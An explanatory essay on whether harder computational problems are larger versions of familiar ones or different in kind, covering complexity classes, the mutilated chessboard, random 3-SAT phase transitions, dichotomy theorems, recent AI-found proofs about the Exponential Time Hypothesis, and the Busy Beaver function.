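# Are Harder Problems Larger Versions of Familiar Ones, or Different in Kind?

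## What makes one problem a different kind of problem from another?

People who study problem solving measure a problem's difficulty by the steps, time, computing power or failed attempts it takes to solve it. Larger and more complicated problems generally take more effort, but researchers have long disagreed about how that effort increases. On the continuous view, it rises steadily, and a solver that can handle one problem can handle a harder one of the same sort by doing more work. The discontinuous view holds that at some points more of the same work stops helping, and the solver needs a new concept or has to ask a different question. The disagreement appears in computer science, psychology and the history of science. It has gained practical importance because many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extrapolate from recent progress to problems that no system has yet solved.

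Some of the disagreement comes from using words loosely, beginning with "problem". In computer science, a problem is a general question with infinitely many cases, such as "is this number prime?", and each case, such as "is 91 prime?", is called an instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* adds the convention that the size of an instance is the length of its description, so the size of a number is how many digits it has, not its value.

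Euclid's method checks whether two whole numbers share a factor larger than 1 by repeated division with remainder, and it never needs more than about five divisions per decimal digit. By contrast, the schoolbook method for finding the factors of a single number tries each smaller number in turn, so every extra digit multiplies the work by ten. There are numbers of around 400 digits, short enough to print in a paragraph, that almost certainly nobody could factor today with any known algorithm and any available computer.

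### Polynomial and exponential growth

The number of steps grows polynomially for one of these methods and exponentially for the other, which is the distinction complexity theorists care about most. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps rises as a fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if each added unit of size multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ. The times below assume a machine that does a billion steps a second.

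| Size n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | 0.9 microseconds | 1.1 billion | 1.1 seconds |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A machine a thousand times faster would let the n² method handle instances about 32 times as large in the same time, but the 2ⁿ method would only go from size 50 to size 60. More computing power can therefore be nearly useless for one method even when it helps another a lot.

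A better method can also save an enormous amount of work without eliminating exponential growth. The travelling salesman problem asks whether some tour of n cities stays within a given total distance. Trying every order of the cities means checking up to n! tours (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). In 1962 Richard Bellman reduced the work to roughly 2ⁿn² steps, which is still exponential. For 20 cities, that means about 420 million steps instead of 2.4 quintillion tours.

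Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by this kind of growth. P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables makes a given formula true. Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2ⁿ settings to try. SAT is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial method for SAT would therefore give a polynomial method for everything in NP. Nobody has found one, and the usual conjecture is that none exists, but this is unproved.

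Undecidable problems are harder still, because no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, even with unlimited time. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that one such problem is determining whether a given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") is valid.

In complexity theory, two problems differ in kind when the number of steps the best possible method needs grows at a different sort of rate. This definition is precise, but it describes the worst case as size goes to infinity, and practice can look quite different. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a method that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps counts as feasible by this standard, although no computer could ever finish it. A method that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as infeasible, although it needs only two steps when n is one million. Despite its worst cases, SAT is often easy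 on the instances that engineers care about.

### Difficulty for which solver?

Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by the best possible method for solving it, including methods nobody has discovered, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the solver. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* recounts a 1965 argument by Alan Cobham, one of the field's founders, that relative difficulty is an intrinsic property of the function to be computed, much as uncomputability is. For a real solver, however, difficulty also depends on which methods it has.

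Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first problem-solving programs in the 1950s, proposed that people solve unfamiliar problems by choosing a move tentatively, imagining the outcome, judging it, and backing up if it looks bad. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes this process as a search through a problem space with three parts: the solver's representation of the problem, the goal, and the moves the solver will consider. Each move leads from one state to another, and a solution is a path that ends at the goal. Because the space depends on the solver, two people can have different spaces for the same problem, and Ohlsson notes that they may not find it equally easy to solve.

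Difficulty in this sense is the effort a problem takes for a particular solver using a particular method, and it can differ greatly from difficulty in Cobham's sense. The clearest example is a puzzle about dominoes.

### The mutilated chessboard

Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off an 8 × 8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover them all?

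In the obvious problem space, the states are partly covered boards and the move is to place another domino. A domino can go in any of 108 positions. The solver places dominoes until it gets stuck, takes some back and tries again. To show that no covering exists, it has to somehow rule out every combination.

The other way is to look at the colours. A domino covers one white square and one black one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, which dominoes can't cover. The same argument applies to every board with an even side, including 10 × 10 and 1000 × 1000. On a board with an odd side, the number of remaining squares is odd, so dominoes can't cover them either.

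McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, offered the puzzle as a challenge to people writing theorem-proving programs. He saw that the impossibility is easy to state in formal logic, but that the colour count is not easy to translate into formal logic. He conjectured that the problem would be very hard for programs.

He was right about that for a long time. Programs usually receive the puzzle as a SAT formula with one variable for each domino position and a rule that every square is covered by exactly one domino. This encoding has no colours, as Heule, Kiesl and Biere stress in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, so a solver would have to invent them before it could count them. The 2018 SAT Competition included boards from 15 × 15 to 20 × 20, and no solver finished either of the two largest within the 5,000-second limit. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman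 and Heule (2026) ran Kissat, a strong modern solver, on the 20 × 20 board and got a proof of over 65 million clauses, each a short either-or statement about domino positions. More hardware would not have helped much, because any proof that uses only resolution, the rule underlying such solvers, must grow exponentially with the board.

In Cobham's sense, the whole family of boards is trivial because the answer is "no" for every size, so a program that only prints "no" is correct on all of them. The more general question of whether dominoes can cover an arbitrary region of squares is also in P. It amounts to pairing each black square with a white neighbour so that no square is left over, and polynomial-time algorithms can solve such pairing problems.

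The wider question also includes boards for which counting colours is not enough. If we remove the two squares next to one corner of a full board, then two squares of the corner's own colour elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour remain. The colour count doesn't rule out a tiling, but none exists, because the corner square has no neighbour left to share a domino with.

For a solver that places dominoes, the 20 × 20 mutilated board is a much larger instance of the 8 × 8 problem, near the limit of what it can solve. For someone who counts colours, it is the same problem with a different number. The domino-placing solver settles the region with the isolated corner immediately, but someone who counts colours needs a new idea for it. Whether a problem is larger or different in kind depends on how it is represented, so it makes little sense to ask which it is before fixing the representation.

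Heule and colleagues made the problem easier without colours, by using a rule about swaps. Two horizontal dominoes, one above the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. So if any full covering exists, one exists without any such horizontal pair, and the solver can forbid that pair everywhere. With this rule and a similar one for three dominoes, an ordinary solver's work grew only as n³, and producing a proof for the 50 × 50 board took about a second. They had noticed the pattern while reading proofs that a modified solver had generated.

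Bryant and colleagues returned to an approach closer to colouring. They gave horizontal dominoes weights of 1 and 2, alternating as the colours of the squares do, and kept a running total for each column, recording only the remainder on division by 3. The total must stay the same from column to column, but at the last column it is wrong. This method scales past n = 1000. In both projects people chose the new moves and machines did the rest, although in the first the hint came from a machine's output.

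### Three things that "a jump in difficulty" can mean

Someone who says that difficulty jumps may be making any of these claims:

- **Steep change.** Cost, or the rate of success, changes a great deal within a narrow range of some parameter.
- **Change in growth.** From one problem to another, the cost goes from polynomial to exponential growth, or no general method exists at all.
- **Change of representation.** The solver cannot reach a solution at any affordable cost in its present problem space, and needs new concepts or moves.

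It is tempting to slide from one of these to another, but each can hold without the rest.

Suppose a method takes n² steps and its user has a budget of a million steps. It solves every instance up to size 1,000 and none from 1,001 on. Success drops from 100% to zero in a single step, while the cost over that step rises by 0.2%. Nothing has happened to the growth rate, and the remedy is a slightly larger budget. (Some steep changes do come from the problems and not from a budget: random formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable near a critical density of constraints.)

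The running times of trial division and Euclid's method grow differently, but neither curve has a special point. 2ⁿ doubles between n = 5 and n = 6, just as it does between n = 50 and n = 51. The apparent bend in its graph moves when the axes are rescaled, and on a logarithmic scale the graph is a straight line. A change in growth also doesn't mean that a better representation would remove the difficulty. No redescription of first-order logic will yield an algorithm that decides whether any given formula is valid, because Church and Turing proved that none exists.

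The original chessboard puzzle involves a change of representation but neither of the other two. It is a single board with no parameter to vary, and it belongs to a family of covering questions that is entirely in P.

A steep curve also differs from a true discontinuity. Suppose that a solver's success rate p depends on some measure of its capability x by the S-shaped formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c)))

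where c is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. The rate climbs from 10% to 90% over a stretch of about 4.4/k. With k = 1 the climb takes more than four units of capability, and anyone who tests at whole units will see it coming. With k = 20 it takes about a fifth of a unit, and the same tests can show failure at one point and success at the next. The function is perfectly continuous in both cases, and finer testing would find the slope. At a real discontinuity there is no slope to find at any resolution. A gap between two measurements therefore cannot establish one by itself, and much of the argument about sudden abilities in AI turns on how fine the measurements were.

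### What the two views predict for AI

The strongest version of the continuous view accepts that difficulty can rise steeply and that solvers sometimes need new concepts. It holds that finding a concept is also a search, in a larger space, and that the effort this search takes rises steadily too. Kaplan and Simon took roughly this view of human insight, using the mutilated checkerboard problem as their test. Other theorists think that insight is a change of representation, and *Insight into the ten-penny problem* summarises the dispute. If the continuous view is right, AI systems should improve fairly smoothly on harder problems as developers add computing power, data and working time. Researchers should be able to predict the results of larger systems from those of smaller ones. Apparent leaps should mostly prove gradual when researchers measure more finely, and no large class of solvable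 problems should stay at zero for long while scores on related problems climb.

The discontinuous view can accept steady progress within a given problem space, but it holds that some problems cannot be solved there with a practical amount of computation, and that performance there is a poor guide to how far away the missing concept is. A domino-placing solver that has managed the 18 × 18 board is no closer to the colour argument than it was at 8 × 8. On this view, AI progress should show plateaus that extra computing power does little to lift, followed by gains that could not be predicted from earlier trends. Failures should cluster by type of problem more than by size. Forecasts extrapolated from past progress should sometimes be too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic, because the next concept might take a week or fifty years to find.

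These predictions are harder to tell apart than they look. According to figures collected by Bryant and colleagues, the largest mutilated boards with published machine proofs grew from about 20 × 20 with plain search to 50 × 50, then 128 × 128, and then past 1000 × 1000. Each advance needed a new proof rule or a new way to describe the board. Yet someone who saw only the four sizes could draw a plausible growth curve through them and expect it to continue. Progress across a field can look smooth even when every advance depends on a new method, so a forecaster using the trend also needs to know whether one method produced all the points.

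## Does difficulty jump at a critical density of constraints?

Random SAT formulas show the best-studied steep change within a family of problems. Near a critical density of constraints, called the threshold, they go from almost all having solutions to almost none. Solvers are also slowest near that density. But a threshold does not always make problems hard, since researchers have found some families that have a threshold and are still easy, and others that become easy with a different method.

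A random 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause is a statement about three different variables picked at random, such as "x₁ is true, or x₅ is false, or x₉ is true", with "true" and "false" equally likely each time. A solution sets the variables so that every clause is true. Researchers vary the ratio of clauses to variables, m/n, which measures how tightly the clauses constrain the variables.

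### Where the threshold lies

A short calculation gives an upper limit on the threshold. Take any one setting of the variables. A random clause fails on it only if all three parts are wrong, which has probability 1/8. The setting therefore survives m independent clauses with probability (7/8)^m, and there are 2ⁿ settings, so

expected number of solutions = 2ⁿ(7/8)^m

The expected number of solutions equals 1 when m/n = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. At any higher ratio, it shrinks exponentially as n grows. The chance that a formula has at least one solution can't exceed the expected number of solutions, so almost all large formulas with a ratio above 5.19 are unsatisfiable.

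*Where do hard problems really exist?* (Marino, 2023) puts the actual change at a lower ratio, 4.267 clauses per variable. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the expected number of solutions is still about 220,000, yet many such formulas have none. Solutions tend to occur together because a clause satisfied by one setting of the variables is probably also satisfied by settings that differ from it in only a few variables. *What makes a phase transition?* (Zweig, Palla and Vicsek, 2010) found that the number of solutions is strongly skewed across satisfiable formulas. A few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average high even when most formulas have none.

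The figure of 4.267 comes from a calculation in statistical physics that many researchers believe to be exact, but simulations have pointed to a lower value. Scott Kirkpatrick and Bart Selman estimated 4.15 ± 0.05 in 1994 from formulas of up to 100 variables. Zweig and colleagues used up to 200 and again found a better fit near the lower value, possibly because the formulas were still too small. The threshold is less sharp in small formulas. The width of the transition shrinks as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of variables, so making it four times narrower takes eight times as many variables.

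### The easy-hard-easy pattern

3-SAT is NP-complete, but early studies of random formulas often found them easy. Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, attribute one such result more to the choice of formulas than to the solver. Goldberg's 1979 analysis of formulas with clauses of varying length implied that a standard solver needs only polynomial time on average. Franco and Paull later showed that a fixed number of random guesses would almost always solve these formulas.

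Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, looked for hard instances of several NP-complete problems by varying one parameter at a time. One was the Hamilton circuit problem, which is to determine whether a network of points and links contains a closed route that visits every point once. They generated random networks with different average numbers of links per point and ran a backtracking search, which undoes its latest choices when it gets stuck, as the domino-placing solver did. The search needed the most computation at the density where the probability of a circuit dropped to almost zero.

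Their second example was colouring the points of a network with K colours so that linked points differ. Earlier researchers had called this problem "almost always easy". Cheeseman and colleagues first simplified each network, for instance by deleting any point with fewer than K links, since some colour is always free for it. These rules eliminated many apparently hard networks entirely. Among the rest, the computing effort peaked sharply at the density of links where colourings became rare. They found a similar peak for SAT, and one for the travelling salesman problem when they varied the spread of the travel costs between cities.

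From these results they conjectured that every NP-complete problem has some parameter with a critical value, and that the hard instances lie near that value. They also conjectured that problems in P have no such transition, or have one only in instances of bounded size.

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) showed in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* that random formulas can be hard if the experimenter picks the right distribution and parameters. They used formulas with a fixed clause length and a backtracking solver called DPLL, which gives one variable a value, simplifies the formula, and tries the other value if it reaches a contradiction. Cook and Mitchell report that, with 50 variables, the solver finished most formulas very quickly when the ratio of clauses to variables was below 3 and needed somewhat more work when it was above 6. Between those ratios, the median number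 of steps was far higher, with a peak near the ratio at which about half the formulas were satisfiable. Another team saw the same pattern with a substantially different algorithm.

At low ratios, a search finds a solution quickly because there are so many. At high ratios, contradictions appear after a few choices, so the search can discard large groups of settings early. Near the threshold, a formula has many very different settings that violate only a few clauses. A backtracking solver can't rule them out until almost every variable has a value, and then it has to undo a lot of work.

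Formulas well above the threshold, however, are easy only compared with those at the peak. Xu and Li's *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions* cites a theorem by Chvátal and Szemerédi that random 3-SAT formulas generally have no short proofs of unsatisfiability by resolution, the rule that also made the mutilated chessboard hard for solvers. So although adding clauses makes these formulas easier, DPLL's work at a fixed ratio well above the threshold still grows exponentially with n, only more slowly than at the peak.

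### How the solutions split into clusters

The set of solutions splits from one large cluster into many separate ones before it disappears. At low ratios, a chain of small changes leads from almost any solution to almost any other, and every step is also a solution. *Phase Transitions of the Typical Algorithmic Complexity of the Random Satisfiability Problem* (Schawe, Bleim and Hartmann, 2017) gives about 3.86 as the ratio where the split occurs. Above it, a solver can move between clusters only by changing many variables at once or passing through settings that violate some clauses.

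Physicists derived this picture by methods that fall well short of proof, and used it to predict the threshold for k-SAT, in which every clause has k variables. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved the prediction correct for every k at or above some constant k₀. Their proof doesn't cover k = 3. Ehud Friedgut had earlier proved that the change in that case becomes ever sharper as n grows, but his theorem doesn't establish whether its position settles at one ratio.

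For large k, the expected-number calculation gives a limit of about 2^k ln 2 − 0.35, close to the true threshold of about 2^k ln 2 − 0.85. Ding and colleagues note that the best algorithm with a proven guarantee at the time worked only up to a ratio of order 2^k(ln k)/k. Between that ratio and the threshold, a large random formula almost certainly has a solution, but nobody knew an efficient way to find one. As k grows, this range takes up nearly the whole satisfiable region. Any jump in the difficulty of finding solutions therefore seems to come far below the threshold.

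### What the overlap gap rules out

Clustering begins at roughly the density where the known efficient algorithms stop working, but *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* (2023) points out that the early work on this link did not prove that any problem was hard. A stricter condition, the overlap gap property, has made it possible to prove hardness for some classes of algorithm. A problem has this property if every pair of its solutions is either very similar or very different.

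*The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) uses the gap to argue against stable algorithms, meaning those whose output changes little when the input changes little. In outline, suppose a stable algorithm could solve almost every random formula. Take two unrelated formulas and turn the first into the second by replacing one clause at a time. The algorithm's answer starts as a solution of the first formula and ends as a solution of the second, typically far from where it started. Each replacement moves the answer only slightly, so at some stage it must be a medium distance from its starting point. If the gap holds for all the formulas along the way, no solution exists at that distance, and the algorithm must have failed.

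This argument applies to any stable algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. One class of stable algorithms computes its answers from low-degree polynomials, which are sums of terms that each depend on only a few pieces of the input. Some researchers suspect that no polynomial-time method does better than this class on random optimisation problems of this kind.

In k-SAT, the basic gap between pairs of solutions appears only at about half the satisfiability threshold, far above the density where known algorithms stop working. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021) gets closer to that point by ruling out certain patterns among several solutions at once. It shows that low-degree polynomials fail above a density that is within a constant factor of the best known algorithm's limit.

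### Thresholds without hardness

The 1991 conjecture about P has a counterexample in random 2-SAT, where each clause has two variables. Cheeseman and colleagues reported that 2-SAT had no phase boundary, but mathematicians soon proved that it has a sharp threshold at exactly one clause per variable. A linear-time method solves every 2-SAT formula, including those at the threshold.

Even for NP-complete problems, a threshold doesn't guarantee hard instances. The Hamilton circuit problem is NP-complete and mathematicians know exactly where its threshold lies, yet Xu and Li report that its random instances are generally not hard, both in theory and in experiments. The 1991 team expected the peak in difficulty they found to stay qualitatively the same with better search heuristics, which now looks doubtful.

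Mixing 2-SAT and 3-SAT shows that worst-case and typical difficulty can differ. In 2+p-SAT, a fraction p of the clauses have three variables and the rest have two. The problem is NP-complete for every p above 0, because a large enough formula can contain a hard 3-SAT formula among its two-variable clauses. But up to a p of about 0.4, random formulas behave much like 2-SAT, and the typical solving time grows only linearly with n. Exponential growth appears only above that value.

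Marino describes an explanation for the difficulty at this threshold based on the backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every best setting. For low p, the backbone grows gradually from nothing as the ratio passes the threshold. For higher p, a sizeable share of the variables joins the backbone at once. A backtracking solver has little information about the right values for backbone variables, so it is likely to set one wrong early and then search a huge number of combinations before it returns to the mistake.

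In *Phase transitions and all that*, Istrate calls the 1991 conjecture inaccurate and gives stronger support to this narrower one. Using a concept closely related to the backbone, he proved that random 3-SAT has a discontinuous transition. He also showed that resolution proofs are exponentially long in every case where he could establish such a transition.

Even so, the result is about resolution, and another method may avoid the difficulty. The standard example is random XOR-SAT, in which each constraint sets whether an odd or even number of its three variables are true. It has a sharp threshold, below which the solutions split into clusters as in 3-SAT. Istrate's theorem also covers XOR-SAT, because such a constraint implies nothing about any one or two of its variables alone. A solver like DPLL therefore needs exponential time on random unsatisfiable formulas just above the threshold.

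But if true counts as 1 and false as 0, each constraint is a linear equation such as

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 (keeping only the remainder on division by 2)

Adding two equations that share a variable cancels it. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, repeats this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. It takes at most about n³ steps for n equations in n variables. The solutions still form clusters, but this bound holds however they are arranged because elimination never has to move between them. The overlap gap argument doesn't apply to elimination because the method isn't stable, meaning that changing one equation can change a large share of the answer.

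*Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) reports the gap in easy optimisation problems too, which suggests that easy problems can have the gap without XOR-SAT's algebra. An overlap gap is strong evidence that particular methods will fail, but weaker evidence that the problem itself is hard. Nobody has found an equivalent of Gaussian elimination for 3-SAT.

A threshold isn't enough to make problems hard, but some random problems have both a proven threshold and proven hardness. Xu and Li studied constraint problems in which the number of possible values per variable grows with the number of variables. The threshold for these problems is known exactly, and Xu and Li proved that almost all instances have no tree-like resolution proofs (the kind that backtracking solvers produce) of less than exponential size.

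### How the peak depends on the method and the question

The point at which random 3-SAT becomes hard also depends on the solver. Schawe and colleagues tested linear programming, which lets variables take fractional values between 0 and 1. If the answer contains only whole numbers, it solves the formula, and the method has found it quickly. They found changes from easy to hard at ratios far below the clustering point of 3.86, and could not match them to any of the many structural changes they measured in the formulas.

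Asking a solver to count all the solutions, rather than decide whether one exists, can remove the peak. A solver that is deciding can stop at the first solution it finds, but it must go through its whole search tree to show that there are none. Zweig and colleagues found that this tree shrinks steadily as the ratio rises. For satisfiable formulas, however, the share of the tree that the solver explores before finding a solution increases, and the two effects together produce a maximum near the threshold. When they measured the work needed to count all the solutions, it fell smoothly with no peak, at least for the sizes they could test. Counting took the most work for the formulas with the fewest clauses, which are the easiest to solve.

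They also doubt that the loss of satisfiability is a phase transition in the physical sense. When a coin is tossed many times, the chance of getting more heads than tails jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as its probability of heads passes 50%, and more tosses make the jump sharper, but nothing special happens to the coin at 50%. They accept the evidence for other transitions in SAT, including clustering. For large k, there is also a wide range of ratios where solutions exist but known efficient algorithms fail to find them, and the stopping rule doesn't explain why.

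The peak also appears outside logical formulas. Cohen and Beck (2017), in *Problem Difficulty and the Phase Transition in Heuristic Search*, studied greedy best-first search, which always continues from whichever state looks closest to the goal. In an abstract model, the hardest instances for this search lay where problems change rapidly from solvable to unsolvable. Grid navigation, the Towers of Hanoi and two other puzzles behaved like the model, but the sliding-tile puzzle deviated from it.

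For random 3-SAT, then, the computation that known methods need to solve typical instances rises to a peak and falls again as constraints are added. With the number of variables fixed, a solver could fail near 4.3 clauses per variable and then succeed again at 8, so its failure at one density is poor evidence that it will fail at every higher one.

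## Can one small addition make a problem intractable or undecidable?

One small addition can make a problem intractable or undecidable in the worst case. SAT can be solved in linear time when each clause has two literals (variables or their negations), but it is NP-complete when each clause has three. Adding one rule or one unknown can also turn a solved problem into one that no known method can solve. These results concern a problem's hardest instances, whereas the thresholds in random formulas concern typical ones.

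### From two literals to three

A clause with two literals is equivalent to two one-way rules. "x or y" means that if x is false then y must be true, and if y is false then x must be true. A solver can therefore guess one value and follow its consequences. Suppose the clauses are "x or y", "not y or z" and "not z or x". If x is false, then y must be true, so z must be true, so x must be true, which is a contradiction. Therefore x is true in every solution.

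If a chain ends without a contradiction, the solver can keep every value in it permanently. Whenever the chain made one literal of a clause false, it made the other true, so every clause is now either satisfied or contains only free variables. The remaining clauses all come from the original formula, so they have a solution if that formula does. If both values of some variable lead to a contradiction, there is no solution. The solver never has to undo any guess but the latest, so n variables require at most 2n chains.

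With three literals, making one of them false leaves a choice between the other two, and the chain can stop there even though the guess was wrong. Take these four clauses:

- not x, or y, or z
- not x, or y, or not z
- not x, or not y, or z
- not x, or not y, or not z

Setting x to true doesn't force the value of any other variable, since each clause still has two open literals. But together the clauses exclude all four combinations of y and z, so no solution has x true. The solver must make a second guess to detect this, and in a larger formula the guesses can nest deeply.

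Allowing a fourth literal causes no further jump in difficulty, because we can split "a or b or c or d" into "a or b or u" and "(not u) or c or d", where u is a new variable. Some value of u satisfies both new clauses exactly when the original clause holds. The same method doesn't reduce three literals to two, because one of the new clauses still has three literals.

Changing the question can matter as much as changing the clauses. When no setting satisfies every clause in a two-literal formula, finding one that satisfies as many as possible is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. 3-SAT can become easy if it is enough to satisfy at least 7/8 of the clauses, because a simple procedure can always do that. But Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is as hard as an NP-complete problem, even when some setting satisfies every clause.

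### The dichotomy theorems

Clause length alone doesn't determine whether a satisfiability problem can be solved in polynomial time. Horn clauses, which have at most one literal without a "not", can be solved in polynomial time at any length. Gaussian elimination does the same for XOR constraints. The XOR constraint "an odd number of x, y and z are true" allows four combinations: any one of the variables alone, or all three. Forbidding the case where all three are true gives "exactly one of x, y and z is true", and deciding whether a set of constraints of this kind can be satisfied is NP-complete.

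A constraint satisfaction problem has a fixed list of allowed constraint types, and an instance can apply them to any number of variables. In 1978 Thomas Schaefer proved that, for variables with two values, every such list gives a problem that is either in P or NP-complete. The lists that give problems in P fall into six families. In one, making every variable true always satisfies every constraint, and in another, making every variable false does. The other four consist of two-literal clauses, linear equations, Horn clauses, and the mirror image of Horn clauses.

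Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured that the same split holds for any finite number of values, which would cover problems such as colouring a map with K colours. Andrei Bulatov proved this in *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs* (2017). Dmitriy Zhuk proved it independently, as *Unifying the Three Algebraic Approaches to the CSP via Minimal Taylor Algebras* (2021) notes. Within this family, adding a constraint type to a problem in P either leaves it in P or makes it NP-complete.

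The dividing line depends on whether there is a useful rule for combining solutions into new ones. For 2-SAT, the rule is a majority vote, which takes three solutions and gives each variable the value it has in at least two of them. If the result violated the clause "x or y", x and y would each be false in at least two of the three solutions. Both would then be false in at least one of them, which is impossible because every solution satisfies the clause. The vote can fail for the clause "x or y or z". If three solutions each make only one of these variables true, and a different one each time, the majority vote makes all three variables false.

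Linear equations have a different rule, which adds three solutions together. *When symmetries are not enough* (2020) describes such rules as a kind of symmetry. A list of constraints is NP-complete if it has as little of this symmetry as 3-colouring, and in P if it has more. Equivalently, according to *Promises Make Finite (Constraint Satisfaction) Problems Infinitary* (2019), a list is NP-complete exactly when its constraints can express 3-SAT.

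### Problems of intermediate difficulty

Other theorems seem to point the opposite way. In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that if P differs from NP, then some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete. His construction switches between SAT and a trivial problem according to the size of the input. Over one range of sizes, the correct answer is the SAT answer, until the first method on a list of all polynomial-time methods has made a mistake. Over the next range, the correct answer is always "no", until the first attempted translation of SAT into the new problem has failed. The ranges keep alternating in this way, so every method and every translation eventually fails, and the problem is neither in P nor NP-complete. Repeating the construction gives infinitely many levels of difficulty.

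The time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, shows that more time makes more problems solvable. For any reasonable time limits f and g, if g grows faster than f × log f, some problem can be solved within g steps but not within f. For example, some problems can be solved in n^2.01 steps but not in n². The proof uses the problem of running a given program on its own text for up to g steps and then giving the opposite of its answer. A program that solved this problem within f steps would, when given its own text, have to give the opposite of its own answer. The theorem does not depend on whether P equals NP. It is also used to prove that some problems have no polynomial-time method, such as deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n × n board.

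These results are compatible with the dichotomy because they apply to a different set of problems. Ladner's theorem and the hierarchy theorem cover every problem a program can define, including problems built to have a certain difficulty. The dichotomy covers only fixed lists of constraint types on variables with finitely many values, and such a list can't make its rules depend on the size of the instance, as Ladner's problem does. Problems in general have very finely spaced levels of difficulty, but most of those levels contain none of the constraint problems made by adding one type of constraint.

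Intermediate problems may also occur naturally. The usual candidates are factoring whole numbers and deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. The dichotomy can also fail when variables have infinitely many possible values, but *New Sufficient Algebraic Conditions for Local Consistency over Homogeneous Structures* (2025) discusses Manuel Bodirsky and Michael Pinsker's 2011 conjecture that it still holds for one large, well-behaved class of these problems.

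### How firm is the gap between 2-SAT and 3-SAT?

The gap exists only if P differs from NP. If the two are equal, the third literal at most raises the exponent in the running time. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the question was still open in December 2026 and that he didn't expect AI to settle it soon.

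A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), holds that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, found by an AI model, that this is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions. Both companies report that they checked their results in Lean, a system that verifies formal proofs mechanically. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the check of OpenAI's result covers a slightly weaker time bound than the written proof, but one that still refutes the hypothesis.

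Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate ETH, are leading an outside review of OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they asked readers not to treat their involvement as certification. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the result as awaiting a verdict from experts.

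If the proofs are right, adding the third literal makes the worst case grow faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. The practical difference from exponential growth could be small. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) grows more slowly than any exponential, but for 1,000 variables it is still about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could finish. In a statement carried by The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements would take significant further research.

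A similar jump in difficulty may now have been proved in algebra. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table of numbers a, b, c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are still sums of products, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. Each sum has more than six billion terms for a 13 × 13 table. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant of an n × n table in about n³ steps, but nobody has found a comparably fast method for the permanent.

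Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic has published a proof of this by one of its Claude models, and that the proof was also checked in Lean. According to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician had checked it. The proof would not settle P versus NP, but it would mean that removing the minus signs makes the problem harder in kind for this type of calculation.

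### One more state in a Turing machine

The Busy Beaver function is a case where the difficulty lies in finding proofs. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. The rule it follows depends on the symbol under the head and on which of a few internal states the machine is in. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps, S(n), that a machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting if its tape starts with only zeros.

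| States | S(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | unknown |

No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, anyone could run an n-state machine for S(n) steps and, if it was still running, know that it would never halt. That would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it.

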